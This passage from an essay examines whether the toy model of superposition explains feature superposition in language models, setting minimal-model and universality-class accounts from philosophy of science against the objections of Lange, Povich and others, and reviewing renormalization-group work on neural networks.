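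The list may also need correcting. The hexagonal lattice gas had to lose a surplus conservation law before it flowed properly, and the toy model may have surplus features too. One suspect is the assumption that features occur independently of one another. Drop it, let q be the probability that both features are active together, and keep the rest of the earlier notation, in which A is the average square of an active value and B the average square of the smaller value when both are active. An antipodal pair now costs (1 + I)qB, while ignoring feature 2 still costs IpA. For I up to 1, sharing wins when

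q/p < IA / ((1 + I)B)

The ratio q/p is the probability that one feature is active given that the other is. For equally important features that are either on or off, the threshold is 1/2. Forming an antipodal pair therefore has no benefit for two features that each occur once in a million inputs but always in the same inputs. The benefit depends on the two features seldom occurring together, which sparsity guarantees only if they are independent.

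The nonlinearity raises a similar doubt. The toy model suppresses interference with a ReLU, but a language model might do it differently, perhaps in a later layer. The two would then share no mechanism for suppressing interference, only the more abstract property that small errors do not add up. Rice's argument about flocking suggests that this property could be enough for the toy model to explain the language model, provided somebody shows that how each suppresses interference is irrelevant.

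#### Why are the other details irrelevant?

The gap between the toy model and its target is widest for language models. A language model has many layers and uses attention to move information between words. It is trained to predict the next word instead of copying its input, and it has to learn its own features, which may be related in complicated ways. The toy model leaves out all of these details, and someone has to show that each one does not matter.

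A renormalization-style answer would define an averaging step for networks, perhaps one that merges groups of features and dimensions, and show that repeating this step shrinks the differences between the toy model and a language model. It is doubtful that networks have the fixed points this requires.

A Fisher-style answer would change the details one at a time. The earlier result that sharing beats dropping at low enough density for *any* distribution of non-negative feature values is a small example. It covers infinitely many distributions with one argument, but only for the same two-feature network.

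In *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (2026), Liu recommends a procedure that would extend such results. It builds a path from the toy model to the real one by changing one thing at a time, varying the network and the data separately. For example, one can keep a realistic image-generating network and cut its training data to ten pictures. Liu offers this procedure in reply to critics of toy models, who often object that a behaviour might not carry over to a real model, or might occur there for different reasons. If the two models behave differently, the behaviour must change somewhere along the path, and finding where shows which detail was responsible.

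If the toy model could be changed step by step into a language model, with superposition present at every step, that would be strong evidence that the changed details are irrelevant. The evidence would be stronger if some measured quantity also stayed the same, such as the exponent relating loss to density or to the number of dimensions, because two systems could both have more features than dimensions for unrelated reasons. Physicists found differences between sandpile models that had looked alike once they compared enough exponents.

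#### Why would such different systems share these features?

The toy model has nonlinearity, limited dimensions and sparsity because Elhage and colleagues built them in. In a language model, these properties have at least three sources. Engineers choose the nonlinear functions. They also limit the number of dimensions, because wider layers cost more to train and run. Sparsity, if present, comes from the text, since a typical sentence concerns very few of the things a language can describe.

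Batterman and Rice would add that a network without these features would fall outside the class and would not show superposition. This is a fair answer only if the class exists and its defining features are necessary, so it depends on the answers to the other two questions. The claim about text needs separate evidence. Training determines a language model's features, and nobody can tell from a sentence how many of them are active or how often two of them occur together. A satisfactory answer would include measurements of both in trained models.

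## The view that shared features explain

Suppose someone makes those measurements and finds that a language model's features are sparse and rarely occur together. Several critics of Batterman and Rice would consider that most of an explanation. On their view, the toy model would explain the language model because the two share the few properties that superposition in the toy model depends on. It would be interesting to know why text is sparse, but the explanation does not require it.

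This is a common features account. Its "features" are properties of a whole system, such as a fluid's symmetry, rather than the features that a network represents.

### Lange's objections and the replies

*On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (Lange 2015) raises three objections to Batterman and Rice, and much of the later debate goes back to those objections.

One objection is that sharing a universality class is a symmetric relation. If being in the same class as water lets the lattice gas explain how water flows, it should also let water explain how the lattice gas flows. Yet scientists do not explain the behaviour of a simplified model by that of a complex real system. Nobody would explain why a network with two features stores them as an antipodal pair by saying that a large language model does something similar.

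McKenna (2021), in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, replies that Lange has mistaken what Batterman and Rice want to explain. They want to explain a pattern that many systems share, such as the parabola that appears in both the lattice gas and real fluids. The explanation is the procedure that discards details and sorts systems into classes. Neither the lattice gas nor water explains the other, so the question of which has priority does not arise.

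This removes the symmetry. But if McKenna is right, the toy model does not, strictly speaking, explain anything about language models, and most people would want to claim that it does. A demonstration that covered both kinds of model would explain the pattern, and the toy model would just be the member of the class that people can solve by hand.

Lange also argues that Batterman and Rice's account turns out to be the kind they oppose. All members of a universality class flow to the same fixed point, and Batterman and Rice rely on this shared property.

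McKenna grants this but denies that it makes Batterman and Rice's view a common features account. They object to the idea that a model explains *because* it meets some standard of accuracy, and "flows to this fixed point" sets no such standard, since a modeller can't work out from it which facts about water the model has to get right. It also explains little by itself. Sums of coin tosses and sums of die rolls both approach the bell curve, and adding that both flow to the same fixed point nearly repeats this. The calculation showing that each step shrinks the lopsidedness and the tails does help explain why they approach it.

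Lange could accept all of that and describe it in his own terms. The calculation shows that independent draws with a finite variance are enough to produce the bell curve, and coin tosses and die rolls both qualify. Demonstrations of universality tend to produce lists of shared properties like this one, so each side can emphasize the part that supports its view. It is hard to see what would settle the dispute.

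The remaining objection matters more for superposition. Batterman and Rice hold that a minimal model explains only if we can say why the shared properties are necessary, why the other details are irrelevant, and why such different systems share those properties. Lange asks why an explanation should have to do all this. A symmetry that explains how a fluid flows does so even if nobody knows where the symmetry comes from. Povich (2016), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, independently makes the same point and argues that the requirement leads to a regress. If it were a mistake to explain something with a fact that itself needs explaining, nearly every explanation would be mistaken, and Batterman and Rice need to give a reason for stopping where they do.

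McKenna thinks the answers have to come first because they justify using the model. Until someone has shown which details are irrelevant, the match between the lattice gas and water could be "a helpful coincidence of mathematical detail". A physicist who trusts the lattice gas enough may still calculate flows with it, but she cannot yet use it to explain them.

Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, gives a narrower and better reply. (RG is the renormalization group.) He is answering Lange and Alexander Reutlinger, who hold that fluids and magnets behave alike near their critical points because they have the same number of dimensions and the same symmetry. But physicists already take universality to mean that the behaviour depends on these two properties and little else, so citing them repeats the fact that needed explaining. Batterman borrows an example from the physicist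 Michael Fisher. If a gigantic computer solved the equations of quantum mechanics for a fluid and printed the correct exponent, we would still not understand why the exponent depends only on dimension and symmetry.

Batterman imagines a dial that gradually turns one system into another, say nickel into iron, or a magnet whose atoms affect only their nearest neighbours into one where they also affect the next nearest. Within a universality class, turning the dial rescales the variables but doesn't change the form of the behaviour. Some dials take a system out of its class, such as one that lets arrows that could only point up or down point in any direction. An explanation of the shared behaviour has to show why its form stays the same under the first kind of change, and why it depends instead on dimension and symmetry.

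Batterman and Rice's third question can be read as asking why the shared properties matter or why the systems have them. Batterman's reply supports asking the first question but gives little support for asking the second, where Lange's objection is most convincing. It would be odd to deny that sparsity explains superposition just because nobody has worked out why most sentences concern so few topics. Asking why sparsity matters is more reasonable, and the two-feature calculation already answers that by showing how the losses from dropping a feature and from sharing a dimension scale with density.

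### Explaining one particular language model

McKenna's reply to the symmetry objection depends on explaining a pattern instead of a single system. The reply may not help someone who wants to know why a particular language model stores more features than it has dimensions.

In 1945 E. A. Guggenheim plotted the densities of eight fluids near their critical points, and, as Batterman recounts, the eight curves coincided after rescaling. Explaining why one fluid's curve has its shape is a different task from explaining why all eight coincide, and Rodriguez (2021), in *Idealizations and Analogies*, warns that people sometimes confuse the two. To explain a single fluid's exponents, it is enough to state its dimension and symmetry and add that every system that shares them has those exponents. That general premise assumes universality, and physicists need the renormalization group to explain why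 the premise is true.

An explanation of one language model could have the same form:

1. This language model has sparse features, too few dimensions for them, a nonlinearity that removes interference, and training that lowers error.
2. Any network with these properties stores more features than it has dimensions.
3. So this language model does.

The kind of demonstration that McKenna defends would establish line 2 but not line 1, which is about one network. McKenna more or less says so, since the conclusion carries over to a particular system only if that system belongs to the class. Someone still has to find out whether it does, and the obvious way is to check for the properties that define the class, as proponents of common features accounts recommended from the start.

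Biologists tested whether bacterial colonies belong to a growth model's class by measuring exponents, without first checking the colonies' defining properties one by one. Researchers might be able to test networks the same way. But if a researcher places a language model in the class because its loss scales in a certain way, she can't then cite its membership to explain that scaling. She would need a different fact for the membership to explain.

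Even with both premises, she would have explained rather little about her network. Batterman uses rainbows to illustrate this. Explaining the colours and spacing of one particular rainbow might require mentioning the sizes and shapes of the raindrops, whereas explaining why rainbows look alike in different showers requires showing that those details hardly matter. People who inspect a particular language model often have the first kind of question, such as why one neuron responds to both recipes and computer code. If they knew that the network belonged to the class, they could expect some sharing of this kind, but they would not know why those two features share a neuron. So the reply defends Batterman and Rice against the objection, but it does not answer questions like this one.

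### Explanation as dependence

Povich also proposes his own account, in which a scientific explanation represents the things in the world that an outcome depends on. One can test an explanation by asking what would have happened if those things had been different. He calls the account "ontic" because dependence is a fact about the world, and "generalized" because the dependence need not be causal.

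Povich's example is liquid crystals. Their molecules are often shaped like rods or bananas and tend to line up, so the liquid has a preferred direction and the ordinary Navier–Stokes equations do not describe it accurately. Its flow depends on the shape of its molecules. Povich doubts that the shape *causes* the flow, because molecules are parts of the liquid and a part does not plausibly cause the behaviour of the whole. Learning that the liquid would have flowed differently with rounder molecules is still explanatory.

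On this account, physicists use the renormalization group to discover which properties matter, and those properties then provide the explanation. Povich adds that the method shows *that* a detail is irrelevant but not *why*. Similarly, consciousness does not seem to depend on the cerebellum, although the cerebral cortex has fewer neurons, but knowing this doesn't tell us why. He concedes in a footnote that this distinction is blurry for the lattice gas. It is also blurry for coin tosses, where the calculation showing that lopsidedness fades also looks much like an explanation of why it fades.

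Povich's main argument is an analogy. Apples, tomatoes and bowling balls all roll down a slope because they are roughly spherical. A physicist could investigate why colour has no effect on rolling, but the explanation doesn't need her results. It also doesn't need to say why apples and bowling balls are both spherical, a question that probably has no good answer. Povich asks why fluids and sex ratios should be any different.

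One difference is that everybody already knows why a round object rolls and a brick does not, so the explanation sounds complete because listeners supply that part themselves. If someone told us that all rolling objects contain an odd number of atoms, we would need to know why that mattered before we called it an explanation. The analogy therefore works well against the demand to explain where shared properties come from, but less well against the demand to explain why they matter.

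The toy model does well on Povich's test as an explanation of its own behaviour. Researchers can change its sparsity, feature importances and ReLU one at a time and see whether two features still share a dimension. The results answer the questions that Povich wants an explanation to answer, but they explain a language model only if the corresponding claims are true of that model.

This also gives common features accounts their own way of dealing with the problem of symmetry. Povich recalls the old example of a flagpole and its shadow. Given the sun's position, anyone can calculate either length from the other, but the shadow depends on the pole, not the reverse. Water and the lattice gas are a slightly different case, since neither depends on the other. Water's flow depends on water's own symmetry and conservation laws. People use the lattice gas to represent these, but have no reason to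 use water to represent the lattice gas.

All such accounts seem to need the premise that one can separate a model's accurate parts from its inaccurate ones, and Rice objects to it. In *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, he argues against treating idealizations as harmless distortions confined to irrelevant features. He thinks that many models distort their targets as wholes, and that appealing to universality is a better way to justify using them.

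The objection has some force. In the toy model, sparsity is a property of input coordinates that exist before training. A language model has no such coordinates. Its features are whatever it has learned to represent, and their sparsity may depend on how it divides up the text. Saying that both have sparse features therefore compares a property of the data alone with one that depends on both the data and the trained network. This doesn't necessarily defeat the view, but it makes the shared property harder to separate from the toy model's other simplifications than the phrase "both have sparse features" suggests.

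### Difference-makers and causes

Other common features accounts cover only causes. Michael Strevens starts from a full causal account of an event and removes or generalizes as much as possible while the account still implies the event. Whatever remains made a difference to the event. A model may then misdescribe the rest, since its falsehoods only mark what made no difference. Michael Weisberg similarly describes minimalist models, which contain only the core causal factors behind a phenomenon.

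Whether a detail makes a difference depends on what is being explained. The toy model draws its feature values from a uniform distribution, while those in language models presumably follow a different one. Changing the distribution shifts the density below which sharing dimensions beats dropping features, but some such density still exists. Someone who follows Strevens would therefore accept the toy model as an explanation of why superposition occurs, but not of the density at which it begins.

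Many philosophers think that renormalization explanations are non-causal. In *Universality Caused*, Sullivan examines three of their reasons and finds each inadequate.

The simplest suggestion is that these explanations leave out causal detail, but many causal explanations do too, including some that cover several systems at once. A helium balloon in an aeroplane cabin drifts forwards during take-off because the acceleration makes the air pressure higher at the back than at the front, and a hydrogen balloon does the same. We can explain both by citing what the gases have in common, without the history of either balloon, and the explanation is still causal. Similarly, biologists explain the resemblance between golden moles and marsupial moles, which are only distantly related, partly by their similar habitats.

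Reutlinger argues, more subtly, that the averaging step turns one mathematical description of a fluid into another, and that descriptions do not precede or follow each other as causes and effects do. Sullivan replies that no act of abstraction is a causal process, and that the question is whether the resulting description still tracks causes in the physical system. She contrasts this with a case where the explanation seems not to be causal. A father cannot divide 23 whole strawberries equally among three children, whatever the strawberries are like, whereas a fluid's behavior at its critical point does depend on what the fluid is like.

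Finally, some locate the explanation in the shape of the whole space of possible systems, which also has no before and after. Sullivan points out that weather services compare many models of the same atmosphere, and that such a comparison can still be about causes. She concludes that the existing arguments do not rule out renormalization explanations being causal, but she does not prove that they are.

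A causal reading is easier to defend for superposition than for critical points, because the data come before the trained weights. Researchers can change the data and retrain to test whether sparsity causes a network to store more features than it has dimensions. The toy model's comparison of losses is closer to what Elliott Sober calls an equilibrium explanation, since it shows where training should end up whatever route it takes. But gradient descent sometimes gets stuck in the arrangement with the higher loss, so the route can matter. When it does, the comparison leaves out a cause that made a difference.

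### Common properties or converging paths

Franklin (2018), in *On the Renormalisation Group Explanation of Universality*, suspects that philosophers disagree partly because they are asking different questions. He describes a traveller who finds that in every house she visits, the youngest child sleeps with its head lower than its feet. One family says this will make the child taller, another that it will make the child cleverer, and a third that it keeps the child's head cool. Each answer explains one family's habit, but the traveller still wants to know why all the families share it.

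Franklin separates three kinds of explanation accordingly, and each has a counterpart for superposition.

| Kind of explanation | What it takes in physics | What it would take for superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | Derive the exponents of each system separately | Show for each network separately why its training ended in superposition |
| Common | Find properties the systems share and show that these suffice for the behaviour | Show that sparse features, scarce dimensions and the rest suffice in any network |
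| Abstract | Show that paths through the space of possible systems converge | Define an averaging step for networks and show that toy models and language models flow to the same point |

An abstract explanation is of little use until someone connects it to actual systems. A diagram of converging arrows explains why fluids resemble magnets only if some arrows start from fluids and others from magnets. Franklin thinks this connection is often missing. When physicists average over blocks of neighbouring atoms, they usually do it for one representative model, such as the Ising model, and then apply its exponents to the whole class. He thinks this assumes universality instead of explaining it. He prefers a second method, which starts from a general formula for a quantity that varies smoothly through space, because one formula can represent many systems.

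Batterman makes the same accusation in return. The general formula contains only even powers of that quantity, so writing it down already assumes the symmetry that the systems share and omits most of what distinguishes them. He thinks that averaging over blocks of atoms provides the justification this starting point needs.

The physics is disputed, but both complaints also apply to superposition. Franklin's applies to anyone who works out a phase diagram for one small network and treats it as a phase diagram of language models. Batterman's would apply to a more general theory of superposition that simply assumed independent, sparse features with given importances. Such a theory would cover many networks, but only because its assumptions had already removed the differences between them.

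Franklin also observes that neither common nor abstract explanations have to use the renormalization group. This helps the shared-properties view, because somebody might still show that a short list of properties suffices for superposition even if networks have no useful averaging step. His later paper, *Universality Reduced* (Franklin 2019), also supports this view. In it, he argues that lower-level facts can explain the scale invariance on which the renormalization argument relies, and that physicists should keep the higher-level explanation anyway.

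### What would have to be true of a language model

On this view, the toy model explains superposition in a language model because both have sparse features, fewer dimensions than features, a nonlinear readout and training that lowers error. The language model must have all four in a stricter sense than these short descriptions suggest, so it is not obvious that it does.

- **Sparse features.** The language model has to represent properties of its input that are each active on few inputs. Features that share a dimension must also seldom be active together.
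- **Too few dimensions.** Every layer has a finite width, but this is not enough. The text has to contain more properties worth representing than the layer has dimensions.
- **A nonlinear readout.** Language models are full of nonlinear functions. But some part of the model has to remove interference between features, as the ReLU does in the toy model.
- **Training that lowers error.** The toy model's loss counts the error in every feature. A language model's loss counts only errors in predicting the next word, so misreading a feature matters only when it makes the prediction worse. Training would have to penalize both missing features and false ones, at least indirectly.

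The language model must have these properties, and its superposition must also *depend* on them. Random starting weights can produce polysemantic neurons, and overlapping directions might likewise be left over from the start of training. A language model could therefore have all four properties but be in superposition for some other reason, just as a round object might reach the bottom of a slope because somebody carried it there. To apply Povich's test, researchers would have to train other versions of the language model and see what happens with denser features or wider layers.

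Some interpretability researchers would require more than shared features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take their field to seek causal-mechanistic explanations, which must follow the steps by which a network gets from its input to its output. The toy model does not share those steps with a language model, so it could not explain the language model in this sense. Povich's account still allows the toy model to explain why the language model has overlapping features, without explaining how the language model computes with them.

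Batterman and Rice need to show that depth, attention, next-word prediction and learned features make no difference to superposition across a whole range of networks, and to explain why. A defender of shared properties can concentrate on one language model and need not explain why attention is irrelevant. But the defender still needs evidence that it is irrelevant, because Povich wants an explanation to represent all and only the properties that matter, and without that evidence nobody could know that a list of four properties is complete.

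If the language model suppresses interference in some way quite unlike a ReLU, defenders of the shared-properties view have a harder task than Batterman and Rice, who need only show that this difference is irrelevant. The defenders have to find a more abstract description that fits both mechanisms and is still specific enough to imply superposition. Rice's discussion of flocking suggests that there may not always be one.

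In another respect, the shared-properties view can explain more. Batterman and Rice's account covers only what is common to a whole class, which probably excludes the density at which features begin to share dimensions. But if researchers measured how sparse and how important a language model's features are, and gave a toy model the same values, then on Povich's account the toy model might explain why that language model stores some features and drops others. Povich's account therefore gives researchers a reason to add measured detail to the toy model, while Batterman and Rice's gives them a reason to keep it simple and study how the pattern survives when details change.

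But the two sides could often accept the same evidence. Suppose a research group builds a series of networks leading from the toy model to a language model and finds superposition in every one. The group then trains the language model on text in which the same features occur together far more often, and the overlap between their directions shrinks. Batterman and Rice would say that the series explains the superposition because it shows which differences are irrelevant and which are not. Povich would say that the group has discovered the properties superposition depends on, and that these properties explain it. Both sides would expect the same result from the next experiment. They would disagree about whether anything was missing only if the group had skipped the series and instead measured the four properties in a single language model, then shown by retraining it that superposition depended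 on them. Povich could call that an explanation of superposition in that model, but Batterman and Rice would still want to know why the model's depth and attention layers had made no difference.

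## The view that no universality class has been shown

Nobody appears to have built the full series of networks leading from the toy model to a language model. Until someone does, a sceptic can accept everything Batterman and Rice say about fluids and magnets and still object that the toy model has not been shown to belong to any universality class. Physicists trust the Ising model as a stand-in for real magnets because they can show that both flow to the same fixed point. Without a comparable result for the toy model and language models, calling the toy model a minimal model is conjecture.

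Universality classes can be identified outside the physics of materials. *Phase Transitions in Mismatched Bayesian Inference for the Ising Model* (2026) studies the reconstruction of a hidden pattern of up and down arrows from noisy evidence, using a statistical model that differs from the one that produced the evidence. In an "uninformative" phase, separate reconstructions agree neither with one another nor with the truth. In an "overconfident" phase they agree with one another but not with the truth, and in an "informative" phase they agree with both. The paper maps these phases onto those of a magnet in which some neighbouring arrows tend to align and others tend to point in opposite directions. Physicists already know the universality classes of that magnet's transitions, so the mapping also gives the classes for the inference problem. Nobody appears to have found a comparable mapping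 for superposition.

### Jumps and critical points

The best-known form of universality occurs at continuous phase transitions. As a magnet approaches its critical temperature, the correlation length, the distance over which arrows tend to point the same way, grows without limit. No particular length then stands out, and quantities follow power laws. The exponents of these laws don't depend on the details of single atoms, so a fluid and a magnet can have the same exponents.

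At a first-order transition, two different states, such as water and steam, have the same free energy, and the temperature at which they do depends on the molecules. The correlation length normally stays finite, so microscopic details still matter and there are no critical exponents to compare.

The toy model's two-feature boundary is of this second kind, since the losses of two separate solutions cross there. The system also has only two features and one dimension, with no distances that could grow. The renormalization group works by averaging repeatedly, but a system of two features can be averaged only once. In the two-feature losses, which scale as p and p², the exponent of the density p is the number of features that must be active at once to cause an error, not a critical exponent.

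The large toy model is a better candidate because it has a continuous transition, from storing some of the features to storing all of them. But Guo and colleagues measured no critical exponents there and did not try to locate the critical point precisely. Results should vary more between repeated training runs near such a point. With ten runs per setting, the stored fraction varied only mildly more just below the transition, and the variation in the loss did not peak.

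Their approximate theory implies an exponent of 1, in a limit that their experiments could not reach. In that limit, when the width m is below the critical width m\*, the stored fraction is m/m\*, so the fraction left out shrinks to zero in proportion to the distance from m\*. This is weak evidence of a shared universality class, because any optimum that moves steadily until it hits a bound behaves this way.

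So critical exponents are unavailable for the two-feature boundary, and they have not been measured for the larger transition. A weaker form of universality is still possible. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) point out that any stable fixed point defines a universality class, because many different small-scale systems can share the large-scale behaviour it describes. Critical points are special cases where this shared behaviour is particularly striking. The bell curve is an ordinary fixed point that involves no transition.

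This weaker kind of class could still support the general claim that sparse features lead to superposition. But researchers would have fewer distinctive numbers to check, and they would still have to find the fixed point.

### What would one average over?

Finding a fixed point requires an averaging step, and there is no agreed one for neural networks. In a magnet the choice is easy, because every atom has neighbours to average it with.

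Greenspan and colleagues want to bring the renormalization group into interpretability. They hope to show that fine detail inside a network, once discarded, can change the behaviour that matters for safety by no more than a known amount. They have no motive to exaggerate the difficulties, which makes their list of what is missing more telling:

- *Scale.* In a language model, "finer" could refer to shorter stretches of text, to weaker patterns of variation in the activations, or to more specific features. These orderings need not coincide.
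- *Locality.* Two parts of a network might count as close because they deal with neighbouring words, because they deal with related meanings, or because they treat the same inputs alike.
- *Rescaling.* Physicists restore the averaged picture to its original size by changing their units of measurement. Quantities in a network have no units, and nobody knows what should take their place.

Proponents of this view add that width and the amount of training data are settings that select a regime, not scales in the required sense. Increasing the toy model's numbers of features and dimensions together is therefore not by itself an averaging step. A large-size limit can simplify a system without showing that it shares a fixed point with any other system.

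One of their examples suggests an averaging step for superposition. Sparse autoencoders re-express a network's activations as sums of many rarely active features. A small autoencoder may have a single "scientist" feature where a larger one has separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. The averaging step would reverse this split by merging features in pairs and counting each merged feature as active whenever either original is.

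If the features are independent and rare, each round of merging halves their number n and roughly doubles their density p. If the number of dimensions m stays the same, the features soon no longer outnumber the dimensions, and superposition disappears. If m also halves, the ratio n/m stays fixed but the density keeps rising. A density of 0.001 reaches 0.23 after eight rounds. In the two-feature calculation, with the second feature a tenth as important as the first, sharing a dimension stops being worthwhile at a density of 0.18.

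Under either rule, the flow leads away from superposition. This alone doesn't rule out a universality class, since the distance from a critical temperature also grows under averaging. But merging in pairs could not show that networks with superposition flow to a common fixed point that also has superposition. A cleverer rule might show this, but nobody has proposed one.

Greenspan and colleagues expect similar trouble in general. They think that averaging a network without a stopping point would leave only meaningless noise, so they would stop at the scale at which someone measures the network's performance or behaviour. This suits their purpose of bounding the effect of discarded detail, but it would not establish a universality class, which depends on where the flow ends. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees that the space of possible networks has fixed points, and that it is unclear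 how close to one a network would have to be to belong to its class.

### A scheme for simpler networks

In *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025) nevertheless carry out every step for a restricted kind of network. They start from a very wide network trained with some random noise, so training can end in many different functions. As the width goes to infinity, the distribution over these functions becomes a Gaussian process, which is a bell curve for whole functions instead of single numbers. A kernel, which measures how similarly the network treats any two inputs, determines the distribution's shape.

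The kernel can be broken down into modes, which are patterns of output across the data. Numbered from the strongest, their strengths λₖ fall as a power law, k to the power −(1 + α), as they do for many real datasets. After training on P examples with noise level κ, the network reproduces this fraction of the target's kth mode:

λₖ / (λₖ + κ/P)

It therefore learns the strong modes almost completely and the weak ones hardly at all, and the threshold between them is where λₖ equals κ/P. In one of their simulations, α is 0.2, κ is about 4 and P is 1,000, so the threshold is near the hundredth mode.

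The mode number serves as the missing scale. The averaging step removes the weakest modes by averaging over all the values they could take. The rescaling step renumbers the remaining modes so that they fill the original range and adjusts the size of the outputs to match.

To find out which details matter, the authors add a term of strength U to the formula for the Gaussian process. This term can represent finite width or a change to the squared-error loss. They think it plausible that quite different small-scale departures from the ideal network all produce the same leading term and change only the value of U.

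U grows as modes are removed, whereas the lopsidedness of a sum of die rolls shrinks as more rolls are added. But the averaging covers only modes that the network cannot learn, so it stops at the threshold. With more training data, the threshold lies further along the list, so fewer modes have to be removed and U grows less. Networks with different values of U therefore become more alike as their training data increase, and all of them approach the Gaussian process. Physicists would call U relevant at large scales and irrelevant at small ones. The same holds for a broad class of perturbations, including all those that do not explicitly weaken the fine modes.

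A simulation supports the scheme. In it, a system trained on 500 examples made larger errors than one trained on 1,000. The paper's equations give the changes to κ and U needed for the smaller dataset. With those changes, the first system's errors matched the second's on the modes they had in common.

This answers anyone who doubts that a trained network can be renormalized at all. But the physics differs considerably from that of magnets, because the modes do not interact only with their neighbours and the equations therefore change as the averaging proceeds. So there is no counterpart of the Wilson–Fisher fixed point, which determines the exponents of the three-dimensional Ising model. The departures from the Gaussian process fade only as powers of P, and Peraza Coppola and colleagues warn that these departures may stay significant at any realistic amount of data.

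A language model is even further away. The theory assumes weak nonlinearity and strong regularization (a heavy penalty on complicated solutions), and in this approximation the error is the same on training data and new data. Superposition poses a more specific problem because it depends on width being scarce. The theory's fixed point is a network of unlimited width, and finite width is only a disturbance that fades as data accumulate. If language models belonged to this class, a shortage of dimensions would make little difference to a model trained on enough text, and the toy model would be a poor guide to it.

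### When "same class" means "behaves alike"

Batterman and Rice do not require the renormalization group, since one of their own examples is Fisher's sex ratio model. A defender of the toy model could therefore drop the search for a fixed point and use "universality class" in a looser sense. But the class might then be just the set of systems that show superposition, and belonging to that set would not explain why a language model shows superposition.

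Philosophers have already been through this with stock-market crashes. In a model by Anders Johansen, Olivier Ledoit and Didier Sornette, traders occupy the points of a network, each wants either to buy or to sell, and each tends to copy its neighbours, much like the arrows in a magnet. The model assumes that the hazard rate h, the chance per unit of time of a crash that has not yet happened, rises as a power law towards a critical time t_c:

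h(t) ≈ B |t − t_c|^(−α)

The modellers borrowed the formula from physics, where it describes how a magnet's response to a small outside field grows near its critical temperature. They did not derive it from the behaviour of traders. Prices tend to oscillate faster and faster before a crash, so they also let the exponent be a complex number, which adds these oscillations to the curve.

Jhun, Palacios and Weatherall conclude in *Market Crashes as Critical Phenomena?* that crashes belong neither to the Ising model's universality class nor to one of their own. Members of a universality class, in the physicist's sense, share an exponent. The exponents for the crashes of 1987 and 1997 differ by less than 5 per cent, but the one for 1929 is substantially different, and a search through 88 years of Dow Jones data found no preferred value.

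They still defend the model. They argue that crashes form a class in the looser sense, because all of them show the accelerating oscillations. They also think the model explains crashes causally. These oscillations point to a hierarchical network, in which some traders influence many others. When imitation links traders on every scale, a small disturbance can spread through the whole market. A regulator who broke up the network could in principle prevent the crash.

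That is a reasonable defence, but it relies little on membership of the looser class. The philosophers accept that the explanation would fail if real traders did not imitate one another in a roughly hierarchical way. The explanation therefore depends on the model being right about certain features of markets, as common features accounts require, and anyone who offers it needs evidence about traders. Defenders of the toy model who appealed to a loose class would also need evidence about the insides of language models.

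Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, offer a current example closer to superposition. They hypothesize that today's language models form a universality class in which one part of the loss is inversely proportional to the model's width, another is inversely proportional to its depth, and a third falls as training time to the power −1/3. Details of data and architecture are supposed to change the coefficients but not these exponents. Liu and Gore say the hypothesis needs further testing.

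Liu and Gore define the class by its exponents, so membership cannot explain why a model has those exponents. The mechanisms they propose could explain it. They attribute the inverse dependence of loss on width to interference between overlapping features, which would connect it directly to the toy model. But the exponent alone does not establish that connection, because they also say that loss is inversely proportional to depth for a different reason, which is that layers make partly independent errors that average out. Critical exponents impressed physicists because they were neither whole numbers nor simple fractions, so two unrelated systems were unlikely to share one by accident. Two unrelated systems could much more easily share an exponent of 1 by accident.

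### Marking out a class piece by piece

Defenders of a looser class have a good reply, which is that they can define the class by the conditions under which the pattern appears. They can find those conditions by changing one thing at a time, as biologists did for the sex ratio. "Same class" then means more than "behaves alike", because the definition lets researchers predict whether a new system will show the pattern, and the prediction can turn out wrong.

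Guo and colleagues provide results of this kind for the large toy model. They varied how strongly features cluster in the same inputs, and the transition from partial to full storage occurred in every case they tested, although more clustering moved it to a larger width. They also made some features more common than others, with the frequency of the ith feature proportional to i to the power −ε. The transition still occurred up to an ε of about 1. When ε was 2, the features no longer divided into a stored and an unstored group, and there was essentially no transition.

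These failures are as useful as the successes because they show where the class ends. The second failure may matter for language. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the ith most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/i, which corresponds to an ε of about 1. Feature frequencies may be distributed quite differently, but if they are similar, language models are close to the edge of the range in which the transition exists.

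The authors can also explain why the transition occurs. Leaving a feature out increases the loss by an amount that does not depend on width, while the interference from storing it falls as the network gets wider, so at some width storing every feature becomes the better choice. This reasoning involves no particular weights and suggests in advance which changes should be harmless, so the authors have done much more than notice a resemblance.

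The sceptic can accept all this and point out that every network in these experiments was a toy model. Guo and colleagues expect similar transitions in other networks, but say that other architectures and losses still need to be checked. Their results make it credible that toy models form a nontrivial universality class, but do not establish whether a language model belongs to it.

### Two meanings of "universality"

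Different networks sometimes learn the same features, as when several image classifiers all develop curve detectors. Interpretability researchers call this universality too, but sharing features does not put networks in the same universality class. A narrow network and a very wide one might learn the same thousand features, even though the narrow one overlaps their directions and the wide one gives each its own dimension.

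Greenspan and colleagues suggest a link between the two senses. They think that if something like the physicist's universality held for networks, it could guarantee that a network's important features, and their order of importance, would not change wildly under small changes to its data, starting weights or architecture. This would follow only if the features survived the averaging, as the pressure of a gas does and the position of a molecule does not. The toy model gives no reason to expect this, because researchers choose its features by hand. So whether two language models share a feature, such as one for French text, is not evidence for or against either model being in the toy model's universality class.

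### Where the three views come apart

The three views disagree partly about what counts as an explanation, which no experiment will settle. The rest of the disagreement depends on three questions of fact.

- *Do individual weights cease to matter as the toy model grows?* If large toy networks with different weights all show the same loss and store the same share of their features, then detail does drop out, at least within the toy model. The sceptic would have to allow it a class of its own. Theorists have solved a large-size version of the toy model, so this question is open to calculation as well as experiment.
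- *Does the phase diagram survive other data, losses and tasks?* Those who think that irrelevance of detail explains can let the boundaries move, but they need the regions to persist. Those who rely on shared features can live with a diagram that changes, provided that someone can trace each change to a property that researchers could measure in a language model. If the regions vanish under modest changes, the sceptic is right about how little the toy model represents.
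- *Do large language models show the same large-scale behaviour?* Both of the other views need them to. Besides having more features than dimensions, language models would need a loss, or an overlap between features, that changes with width and sparsity as it does in the toy model.

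## Whether individual weights cease to matter as the toy model grows

When all features are alike, individual weights mostly cease to matter in a large toy model. Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger's *The Persian Rug* (2024) trained networks with up to 8,192 features and found that the loss depended on only three numbers computed from the weights. Weights they set by hand, in a regular pattern that trained weights lack, gave essentially the same loss.

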